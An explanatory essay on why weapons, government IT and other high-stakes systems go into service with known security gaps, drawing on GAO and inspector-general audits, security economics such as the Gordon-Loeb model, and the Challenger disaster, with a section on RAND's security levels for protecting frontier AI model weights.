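# Why high-stakes systems ship with known security gaps, and what that predicts for AI developers

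## Known security gaps and who decides to accept them

A known security gap is a weakness that the people responsible for a system know about when they put it into use or keep it running. Weapons, railways, industrial plants and government cloud services have gone into service with gaps such as unencrypted radio links, default passwords and controls that execute any command they receive. The practice is old, usually lawful and sometimes sensible. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar choice, because they can release a product before they can fully protect it.

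GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws the usual distinction between vulnerability, threat and risk, using definitions from the National Research Council. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the US government for Congress.) A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to get into a system or to affect the secrecy, accuracy or availability of what it holds. A threat is anything that can exploit the weakness, on purpose or by accident. Risk depends on the vulnerability, the threat and how bad the consequences would be. An owner can therefore admit a vulnerability but still call the risk small, arguing that nobody able to exploit it wants to or that little harm would follow.

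Who knew about a weakness matters as much as how serious it was. If neither the maker nor the owner had found it, it was not a known gap, and the remedy is better testing. Often, though, engineers or testers know of a weakness and the person who approves the system does not. Some approvers never check the risks. Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023) reports on a watchdog's review of five cloud systems across the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Navy. Others check but have too little information. GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017) covers a report in which auditors wrote that assessors at the US Office of Personnel Management lacked enough accurate information to make valid decisions about risk. Risk acceptance in the strict sense happens when someone with authority knows about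 the gap and decides to run the system anyway.

Managers can accept a security risk without knowing what the weakness is, by skipping the check that might find it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024), which audits the US Department of Defense, found that managers of a military satellite programme could skip security checks on their software without having to record the resulting risk in the programme's protection plan. If they don't record it, a later reader of the plan cannot tell that anyone accepted the risk.

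### The basic protections

Most of the gaps at issue are missing protections that any security textbook covers.

- Authentication makes a person or device prove its identity, which stops a stranger from logging in or sending commands in someone else's name.
- Encryption scrambles data so that an eavesdropper on a link, or a thief with a disk, cannot read it.
- Access limits give users only what their jobs require, so that one stolen account does not open the whole system.
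- Changing default passwords shuts out anyone who can look up the factory setting. The 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, used malware that searched the internet for devices with such passwords.
- Patching, the installation of a vendor's fixes, closes holes that the vendor has already announced and that attackers can therefore read about too.
- Log review catches an intruder who has got past everything else. It does not prevent entry, but it can shorten the stay.

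None of these protections is unusual, but several are hard to add late. GAO notes that designers need to build many protections in early, and that adding them after the design is settled is harder and costs more.

### How an official accepts a risk

US federal agencies have the most formal procedure for accepting a known gap. Every federal system needs an authorisation to operate, a signed decision by a senior "authorising official" that the risk of running it is acceptable. The rules are in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in December 2018. The system's owner rates how sensitive the system is, then selects protections from a catalogue and installs them. Assessors check the work and report what is missing. The official then approves or refuses the system based on their report, the security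 plan and a list of deferred fixes.

The list of deferred fixes is called the plan of action and milestones. For each weakness the agency means to correct, it lists the tasks, the resources they need and the target dates, which may fall after the system goes into use. Only the authorising official may accept the remaining risk. The official cannot delegate that decision or also be the system's owner, and must weigh harm to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to the agency.

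NIST does not require an entry in the plan for a weakness that the official accepts outright. The weakness stays in the assessors' report, where staff should monitor it. Findings that system owners judge inconsequential also stay in that report. The plan therefore lists the fixes an agency has promised to make later, and a short list may mean that the agency has fixed most of its weaknesses or that it has accepted many of them.

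The promises do not always hold. Inspectors who carried out the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026) found that parts of the US Department of Agriculture had left out completion dates and milestones and had not fixed weaknesses promptly. The department's technology office cited a lack of resources, but had arranged no stopgap for the meantime. The department also has a form for accepting the risk of an outdated system that managers keep for business reasons, with a place to say whether other safeguards make up for the weakness. The US tax agency has had similar trouble. It failed to review nearly 75 percent of its security weaknesses on time, partly for want of staff, according to MeriTalk's *TIGTA Clobbers IRS for Slow Work on Security Weaknesses*, a trade-press account of TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved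 and Effectively Managed* (2023). (TIGTA is the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.)

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how military officials authorise systems from day to day. An official may answer for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. Officials cannot know each system well, so familiar-looking paperwork gets through more easily, whatever the state of the system. Authorisations last one to three years, and officials tend not to look at a system again until its authorisation expires. Programmes that cannot find an official with time to spare go "authorizing official shopping", which favours officials who seem to ask for the least.

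According to Carroll, these officials mostly have an incentive to refuse or ask for more paperwork, because they can be blamed for a breach but not for a delay. In her hypothetical drone programme, the official wants every protection in place before signing, for fear that the programme will add nothing afterwards. That fear looks reasonable given what the inspectors found about deferred fixes. But refusing can also do harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software whose fixes were still awaiting authorisation. Her evidence is testimony and documents. She looked for baseline figures on how long authorisations take and found none, so nobody can yet weigh the delay the procedure causes against the security it adds.

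In September 2025, almost a year before Carroll's brief appeared, the Pentagon announced a replacement for its version of the framework, with more automation and continuous monitoring, as MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported. The diagram in the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* keeps an authorisation step, so someone will still have to sign the authorisation.

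Private companies also accept known gaps, but less formally. A product manager sets a launch date, or an executive turns down a request for engineers, and the product ships with the gap. Unless a regulator or a customer demands it, the company doesn't have to name one person who may accept the risk, bar that person from also owning the product, or count harm to outsiders. Some firms keep a register of risks, and others leave only a message thread. Outsiders therefore often can't tell an accepted risk from one that nobody noticed, at least until a court or an investigator obtains the files.

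### Candidate reasons for leaving a gap open

Six explanations come up again and again, and they are easier to list than to tell apart.

Schedule is the most familiar reason for accepting a security gap. Programme managers answer for delivering on time and within budget, and Carroll observes that good security is visible only as an absence of failures. Cost is a related but separate reason, because a gap that was cheap to prevent during design can become expensive to close once the equipment is in service. Backward compatibility is a third, because new equipment has to work with what is already in use. If half a fleet has radios that cannot decrypt, the other half has to transmit unencrypted to reach them. Ease of use is a fourth. A soldier or plant operator is far more likely to suffer from a slow network or a locked account than from a targeted attack, and may rationally resent the protection.

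The other two are missing requirements and disbelief in the threat. Officials told GAO that until about 2014 many weapon programmes began with no high-level security requirement, and some then tried to avoid security tests by arguing that they had no requirement to meet. Disbelief in the threat can persist despite a clear requirement and even a failed test. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that a real enemy would not be limited by a test's schedule or budget.

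The reasons managers give for leaving a gap open are weak evidence of their actual reasons, since a manager who doesn't believe in the threat can blame cost, and one who is short of money can claim not to believe in the threat. Cases where one factor changes and the others stay the same are more informative. If a new rule closes gaps without any new money, cost was not the main obstacle. If gaps stay open long after launch, the schedule was not the only obstacle.

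Some gaps stay open for good reasons. One weapon programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. A faulty patch that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft. GAO accepted that such delays can be valid, but pointed out that the weapons operate with known vulnerabilities in the meantime.

### Frontier AI developers and the five security levels

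Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Their most valuable secret is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whoever copies the weights has the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and pays to run it but not to train it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that training GPT-4, then a leading model, cost $78 million, while generating a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

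RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker that a developer's protection of its model weights can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups putting in moderate effort |
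| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies; operations that top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of targets that such a state puts first |

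The levels are cumulative. SL1 covers basic protections, including multifactor authentication, sound password practice, access logs and fairly regular software updates. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This complicates any comparison with older systems, because a developer that falls short of SL5 has a known gap but cannot close it as quickly as an owner can change a password. The developer has to decide whether to build and run the model before adequate protection exists.

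The scale is based on expert judgement from interviews with 32 specialists. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic and organisational theory can predict the direction of a manager's incentives, but not their strength. Audits come closer to providing numbers, but they have limits. GAO drew programme officials' explanations from nine programmes it had chosen deliberately, and warned that the sample does not generalise. Its best-known finding, that testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined, concerned systems still in development, some of which may have been fixed before they entered service. Case histories and breach investigations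 provide better evidence of motive because they can show who received a warning and what that person did with it, although hindsight can make one memo among hundreds look decisive. The best evidence about causes comes from experiments and rule changes, in which one factor changes while the others stay roughly constant. These are scarce, and often involve people or systems very different from those in a weapons programme.

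Cases and breach files are also a biased sample, because people collect them after something has gone wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems run with a known gap, and that attackers break into 10 percent of those (20 systems) and 1 percent of the other 800 (8 systems). Someone who reads all 28 investigations will find a known gap in 20 of them, or 71 percent, and may conclude that most organisations ignore their weaknesses, although only 20 percent of all the systems have a known gap. The 28 files alone also cannot establish that a known gap makes a break-in ten times more likely in this example, because they leave out the 972 systems that attackers did not break into.

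Some audits find little wrong, and these attract less attention. In February 2021 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that officials in charge of weapon systems already in service had followed the risk framework and acted to reduce the risks. The personnel office's auditors also said that a system without a valid authorisation is not necessarily insecure, but is much more likely to contain weaknesses that nobody has identified.

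Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The public record is therefore least complete for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

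## What economics and organisational theory predict

Economists' main explanation for known gaps is that the person who could close one often does not bear the loss when someone exploits it. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had studied cash machine fraud, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity comes at least as much from perverse incentives as from weak technology. When a customer in the United States disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

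Five years later, Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* attributed the British result to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks may well have differed in other ways, so it cannot isolate liability as the cause. It does suggest that a security budget is a poor measure of care, since British banks had larger budgets and worse fraud.

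### Harm that falls on other people

Unlike a bank's customers, the victims of a security gap often have no contract with the system's owner. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer user might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon. The White House Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such externalities may lead private firms, acting rationally, to spend less on security than society would want.

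The problem can get worse when several people share a defence. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. The city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch, so adding families makes it less safe. The same is true of a computer network that an intruder can enter through any one unprotected machine. If safety depends instead on everyone's combined effort, adding people helps, but those with the most to gain do the work and the rest benefit without contributing.

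Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, modelled infections that spread between connected computers and proved that owners who decide for themselves always invest less in protection than would be best for the group. In some versions of the model, each owner gains more from protection as others adopt it, so the group can get stuck with hardly anyone protected, even though everyone would be better off if they all adopted it together.

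### Buyers who cannot judge what they are buying

If buyers could recognise a secure product, they might pay more for it, and sellers would have a reason to make one. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain why this often fails. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons remain on sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

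Anderson and Moore argue that software works the same way. Vendors claim that their products are secure, but buyers cannot check, so they will not pay extra for security. The comparison is imperfect because a car's owner knows its faults, while a software vendor often does not know how secure its product is. That difference disappears when the vendor knows about a gap.

Vendors can also keep buyers ignorant. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) traces bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws, to the browser company Netscape, which in 1995 paid for reports on condition that nobody published them. On HackerOne, a large platform that now runs bug bounties for many firms, the public can see only about a fifth of the reports. Firms have little reason to allow publication because it mostly helps other people.

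Whether independent certification helps depends on who pays the certifier. Anderson observed that vendors who pay for their own security evaluations look for the most lenient evaluator, much as Carroll found military programmes looking for lenient authorising officials. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Benjamin Edelman in which about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those certified by one large vendor. In a Bank of Canada model, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), firms underinvest in security because clients cannot observe their spending. Either a minimum standard or a rule that makes firms bear their clients' losses corrects this in the model, but how well either works in practice is an empirical question.

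The lemons argument applies less well to an army with its own test teams. According to GAO, officials had their testers' findings and dismissed them. Anderson suggests a different incentive for such buyers, noting that managers often buy products they know to be defective from big-name suppliers because they are unlikely to be fired for it.

### The reward for being first

Some products become more useful as more people use them. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and switching products is expensive for customers. Anderson argues that these conditions tend to produce one dominant firm, so an early lead can be worth far more than a good first version. He considers the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

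Security can also make a product less attractive. A new platform needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict access controls make their work harder. Anderson and Moore write that platform vendors therefore commonly ignore security while they build their market position, then add too much of it once they dominate, to lock customers in. This implies that gaps should shrink after a firm has won its market, and that gaps at a government office with no competitors need another explanation, such as a deadline.

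Some flaws will ship however long a firm waits. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would require 100 million hours.) Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, reaches a similar view from the theory of computation, and recommends quick patching and resilient design over trying to find every flaw.

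Neither argument justifies leaving a known gap open. Nobody has to search through a million bugs to find a default password that the manufacturer prints in the manual. Changing the password stops attackers from using it to get in, although they may still find another way.

### How much protection is worth buying

Even a firm that bears every loss itself should leave some risk in place, because at some point more protection costs more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of where that point lies. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no extra protection, and S(z, v) the chance after it spends z. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The firm chooses z to maximise

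(v − S(z, v))L − z

The first term is the expected loss the spending prevents, and the second is the spending itself. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

For two families of curve, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), the model's optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of vL, the expected loss without protection. Here α and β measure how effective the spending is. The optimum is often much lower, and with β = 1 in the first formula it never exceeds 25 percent of vL.

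Lelarge later proved the same bound for any curve whose logarithm is convex, meaning roughly that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. If z\* is the best spending and S\* is the risk that remains after it, the slope of log S at z\* is −1/(S\*L). A convex curve lies on or above its tangent, so following the tangent back to zero spending gives log v ≥ log S\* + z\*/(S\*L). The last term, r = z\*/(S\*L), is the spending divided by the expected loss that remains. Rearranging gives z\* ≤ r·e^(−r)·vL, and since r·e^(−r) is never larger than 1/e, z\* is at most vL/e.

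The bound can fail if protection becomes more effective, in percentage terms, as it nears completion. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, using curves that Gordon and Loeb's assumptions rule out. Willemson kept their assumptions in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) and constructed cases in which the best spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one condition on the smoothness of the curve raised this to nearly 100 percent.

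A simple limiting case shows why. Suppose the expected loss is $64 million, complete protection costs $60 million, and each dollar spent reduces the expected loss by the same amount. Each dollar then saves about $1.07, so the firm should spend the whole $60 million. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article about the model, lists the exceptions alongside Lelarge's proof.

The 37 percent figure therefore holds only for certain curves, and nobody has established which curve real systems follow. Willemson examined a Japanese email-virus study in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010). The study seemed to support curves of the form v^(αz + 1), but it had compared only Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves, and Willemson judged the evidence "rather remote".

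The choice of curve matters most when a system is highly vulnerable. Under v/(αz + 1)^β, optimal spending never falls as vulnerability rises. Under v^(αz + 1), it drops to zero for a nearly defenceless system, because spending barely reduces the chance of a breach. In one of Gordon and Loeb's illustrations, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Leaving the most exposed system alone could therefore be a mistake or a sensible choice, depending on a curve that the owner probably doesn't know.

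### A worked example, with and without delay

In this example, an attack is certain and succeeds with probability S = v/(z + 1), where z is security spending in millions of dollars and v = 0.64 is the probability of a breach with no spending. If a breach would cost the firm $100 million, its expected loss without protection is $64 million. Each extra dollar of security reduces that loss by more than a dollar until 64/(z + 1)² = 1, so the firm does best by spending $7 million. If the same breach would cost society as a whole $10 billion, the condition becomes 6,400/(z + 1)² = 1, and the best level of spending for society is $79 million.

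| | Counting the firm's loss ($100m) | Counting society's loss ($10bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without protection | $64m | $6,400m |
| Best spending | $7m | $79m |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 8% | 0.8% |
| Remaining expected loss | $8m | $80m |
| Spending plus remaining loss | $15m | $159m |

A firm that spends $7 million has made no error by its own accounts, but it leaves society with an expected loss of $800 million. Spending another $72 million would have cut that loss to $80 million. The society column also applies the model outside its intended scope. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because they assumed a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes. A society that particularly feared a $10 billion loss would want to spend more than $79 million.

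The model treats everything as happening at once, so it also leaves out any advantage from launching first. If protecting the product delays its launch, protection costs the firm $7 million, plus $8 million in remaining expected loss, plus whatever the delay costs. Launching unprotected costs $64 million in expected loss, so the firm ships unprotected if the delay would cost more than $49 million. At $5 million a week, a ten-week delay would cost $50 million.

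The firm's security spending drops abruptly as the delay gets more expensive, from $7 million when the delay costs $48 million to nothing when it costs $50 million. Counting society's loss, and assuming the firm would spend the full $79 million, waiting would be worth it up to a delay cost of about $6.2 billion. If the delay costs between $49 million and about $6.2 billion, the firm ships even though waiting would be better for society.

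Those figures assume that an unprotected product stays unprotected, but firms usually tell themselves that they will fix it later. Suppose the firm can retrofit the same protection for $14 million, twice the original price, after a tenth of the risk has passed. It then expects to lose $6.4 million before the retrofit and $7.2 million after it, which brings the total cost to $27.6 million. Shipping now and retrofitting later therefore beats waiting once the delay would cost more than $12.6 million, about a quarter of the earlier threshold. But if the retrofit turns out to cost more than about $50 million, the firm will do better to leave the gap open for good, even if its managers sincerely promised to fix it.

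*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) treats timing in more detail. In this model, attacks come in bursts and protection wears out. An owner who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does better in simulations than one who fixes a budget in advance. The model also implies that a quiet spell is a reason to spend less, at least for an owner who has judged the pattern of attacks correctly.

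### Why new equipment keeps old weaknesses

Switching costs give even a dominant seller a reason to leave a gap open. A customer who buys a platform also buys programs and accessories that work only with it. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a firm's customer base should equal the total cost of its customers switching to a competitor. A security fix that breaks customers' old equipment makes them pay part of that cost even if they stay, so some will leave. The seller can avoid this by keeping the old, unprotected mode working. Anderson does not discuss backward compatibility by name, but this incentive follows from his argument.

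An owner with no competitors, such as an army, faces a similar trade-off. Suppose it has 1,000 radios that all talk to one another, and an encrypted link needs a new $10,000 radio at each end. Replacing one radio protects no links, and replacing half of them costs $5 million but protects only a quarter of the links.

Anderson and Moore describe the same problem on the internet. In 2006, more secure versions existed of the systems that look up addresses and route traffic, but early adopters gained little until others joined. If everyone waits for others to go first, nobody adopts the protection. SSH, which secures remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic between machines, avoided this problem because a firm could benefit from using them internally. Fax machines spread in the same way, as companies first bought them to connect their own offices. A protection that works without anyone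 else's cooperation can therefore spread while a cheaper one that needs cooperation stalls.

### How a danger becomes normal

The economic accounts assume that somebody weighs costs against benefits, even if they count only their own. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) calls the harmful version of this person an "amoral calculator". She had expected to find such people at NASA when she began studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

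Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that 34 people in three locations held a teleconference the evening before the launch, because forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in that cold. NASA officials objected to this advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

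The Challenger disaster at first looked to Vaughan like "a typical case of misconduct", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but she changed her mind as she worked through the records. In *Theorizing disaster*, her account of her method, she explains that correcting her own mistakes led her to mistakes in the documentary record.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) attributes the Challenger disaster to a mistake made by people who were mostly following the rules. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When some early flights came back with damaged O-rings, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, classed the damage as an acceptable risk and flew again. They could then judge new damage against what they had already accepted, and the original design mattered less each time. Vaughan called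 this the normalisation of deviance. AHRQ PSNet's 2005 summary of the book, written for people who work on patient safety, highlights another cause, which is that separate groups tended to keep their knowledge to themselves.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle programme had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, but a shuttle with a 4 percent chance of disaster on every flight would still complete 24 flights safely about 38 percent of the time. A record without incidents is even weaker evidence in security, because an attacker who finds a gap can wait to use it until it is most useful.

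Other explanations of Challenger compete with Vaughan's. According to Astronomy magazine, the dominant theory until 1996 was groupthink, in which people put group harmony ahead of their doubts. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. On this view, the danger had not become normal to the engineers who argued against the launch, and they lost because their managers could overrule them. I think Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the final decision to launch.

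The case was also studied because it ended in disaster, a common source of bias. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 appeared to confirm the theory, and the official investigation adopted it. But Vaughan notes in *NASA Revisited* that she worked for the investigation board and wrote a chapter of its report, so the investigation was not an independent test of the theory.

### Where the predictions differ

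Almost all of these explanations fit a new product with a default password, but they differ on who bears the loss, how the gap changes over time and whether the protection works without partners.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | A firm closes gaps that threaten its own money and leaves open equally cheap ones that threaten strangers | It neglects both alike |
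| Market for lemons | Products improve once buyers can compare their security, with no change in who pays for breaches | Well-informed buyers accept the same gaps |
| Reward for being first | Gaps shrink after a seller has won its market | Sellers with no rivals launch with the same gaps |
| Switching costs | Protections that help a lone adopter spread, while cheap ones that need partners stall | Entirely new systems, with nothing old to connect to, have the same gaps |
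| Limited value of protection (Gordon-Loeb) | An owner who bears the whole loss still leaves some gaps open | Such owners ignore gaps that cost almost nothing to close |
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff accept more risk after each uneventful year, although costs and threats have not changed | Staff accepted the full risk on the first day, or hid it |

Normalisation and a rational response to a lack of incidents are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because both lead an owner to relax. After bad news, such as a failed test or an attack on a similar system, an owner who is calculating correctly should spend more, whereas one who has come to see the gap as normal will tend to explain the news away. The weapons officials who called their test results unrealistic look more like the second kind of owner, although a manager who would bear none of the loss has a reason to make the same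 argument.

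## What audits of weapon systems found

The US Department of Defense doesn't race competitors to market, employs its own test teams and would suffer if its weapons failed in a war. If known security gaps came only from competition, ill-informed buyers and harm that falls on others, its weapons should have few of them. In October 2018, GAO published its first report specifically on the cybersecurity of weapons the department was buying. At the time, the department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapon programmes.

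The auditors read reports of security tests that military teams ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, including at least one programme from each service. They also interviewed the military test organisations, the National Security Agency and officials at nine programmes. They picked the nine by judgement to cover every service and several kinds of weapon. The test reports are good evidence of what an attacker could have done to the weapons tested. The interviews suggest reasons for the weaknesses, but don't show how common each reason was.

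### What the test teams managed to do

GAO reported that operational tests found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the programmes tested. These tests take place late in development and help officials decide whether to field a weapon. A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so the testers looked it up online and logged in as administrators.

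One protection often failed because another was missing. One weapon limited what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. On another weapon, testers could see the operators' screens and interfere with the system while the operators were working. One team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue, and another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. Some weapons partly shut down when testers scanned them, which is one of the first things most attackers would do, and one test had to stop for safety reasons after a scan.

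Operators often failed to notice the testers' intrusions. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went undetected even though it was being deliberately "noisy". Several systems recorded the intrusion in logs that nobody reviewed. On one weapon, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

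Those last two cases resemble the normalisation that Vaughan described at NASA, since the operators had learned to treat warning signs as routine. But they concern the people who used the weapons, so they explain little about why managers left the passwords and links unprotected.

Some programmes did better than others. One weapon system satisfactorily blocked remote attackers, but not malicious authorised users or visitors with physical access.

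### How far to trust the test results

GAO warned that each example came from a single weapon. It withheld the weapons' names and the details of their weaknesses, and offered Congress a classified briefing. So outsiders cannot count how many weapons had default passwords or check whether the worst examples came from important systems.

One Pentagon test official objected to examples like the nine-second password, saying that the time needed to break a password or enter a system is a poor measure of security. A determined enemy could spend months or years on an attack, the official said, so a few hours or days would make no difference. GAO kept the example only to show how easily the testers got in. The objection is fair when the attacker is a leading state, but a password that testers can guess in nine seconds would not stop an amateur.

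The tests probably also missed many weaknesses. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers looked for the easiest way in, not every way in. They mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and they generally did not test the industrial control systems that run equipment such as a ship's engines. In one case the weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack.

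Some programmes had avoided testing, so the tested weapons were not a random sample either. The "nearly all" finding is therefore strong evidence that serious weaknesses were common among tested weapons late in development, but much weaker evidence of how many remained once the weapons were in service.

### Which weaknesses were already known

Most of GAO's examples do not show whether anyone in charge knew about the weakness beforehand, but two test reports do. In one, the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Programme officials said they had identified a solution but for some reason nobody had put it in place, and they blamed contractor error. In the other, testers exploited 10 weaknesses that earlier assessments had listed.

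If the officials' explanation of the 19 open weaknesses is true, the programme meant to fix them but did not check that the contractor had done the work. An owner can therefore leave a known gap open without ever weighing the risk and accepting it, much as the civilian agencies did when they let their lists of deferred fixes go out of date.

Other known gaps were more excusable. One programme could not finish testing its patches within a 21-day deadline. More money might shorten the tests, but a stricter deadline would not. Patches can also be delayed because some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular locations.

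### Why programmes neglected security

The cause GAO documents best is the lack of cybersecurity requirements. A US weapon programme starts with a short list of "key performance parameters", the most important things the weapon must be able to do. These guide the design, and senior officials later use them to judge the programme's progress. Until it was revised in 2015, the Pentagon's main requirements policy did not require programmes to consider cyberattack when setting these parameters. Officials on the Joint Staff, which oversees requirements, said the early studies that compared candidate weapons did not consider cybersecurity either. The Pentagon could therefore choose the more vulnerable of two designs without knowing it.

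Test teams did fewer assessments before about 2014 than afterwards, because programmes used the lack of a requirement to argue against testing. This probably kept the problem going, since an untested programme had no bad results showing that it needed a requirement.

Test officials also told GAO that many people in the Defense Department had not thought cybersecurity applied to weapons. Several programme officials thought weapons were safer than other systems because they usually had no direct connection to the internet. But weapons also take in outside signals through radio and radar receivers, which an attacker may be able to use. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) later reported that relatively simple cyberattacks using radio signals had caused "critical mission disruptions" in fiscal year 2023.

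Officials at one defence agency told GAO that their systems were secure, but they listed the security controls they had installed and could not point to any test results. The authorisation process encourages this because it requires a record of controls. Yet the weapon whose unencrypted messages revealed an administrator's password had a control limiting access, which would have appeared on such a list. Other officials told GAO that test results are a better guide to security than compliance paperwork. For the same reason, the DoD Office of Inspector General's more favourable 2021 audit is limited evidence that weapons are secure, because officials can follow the risk framework and still have a weapon that a test team can break into.

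Normalisation does not explain this early confidence well, because some of these officials were confident about weapons that nobody had yet tested. They seem to have assumed from the start that weapons were safe.

Secrecy kept some officials from learning about weaknesses that others in the department had already found. The department usually classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher, because an enemy who learned of them would know where to attack. Officials who assessed weapons therefore could not share specific findings with other programmes. One programme had no information about the weaknesses of the many systems its weapon connected to. Experts told GAO that flawed designs still turned up in new systems because the designers did not know that the same designs had caused trouble elsewhere.

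The department also had trouble keeping people who could have advised its managers. GAO cited a 2014 RAND study that found the most capable specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the department's pay scale. Test officials said their staff tended to gain experience and then leave for private companies.

### From new policies to contracts

The department began changing its rules in 2014 and had issued or revised at least 15 policies and guidance documents by the time of the audit. In one, it told testers to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. In another, from 2017, it made cybersecurity a requirement for every acquisition programme. GAO thought the changes were steps in the right direction but warned that the changes to requirements applied mainly to new programmes, which might not reach operational testing for many years.

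A policy also has little effect on a contractor unless the programme writes it into the contract. In a March 2021 report on contracts, also titled *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, GAO found that three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Some contracts also did not specify how the government would check the work or decide whether to accept it. Only the Air Force had issued service-wide guidance on writing these requirements into contracts.

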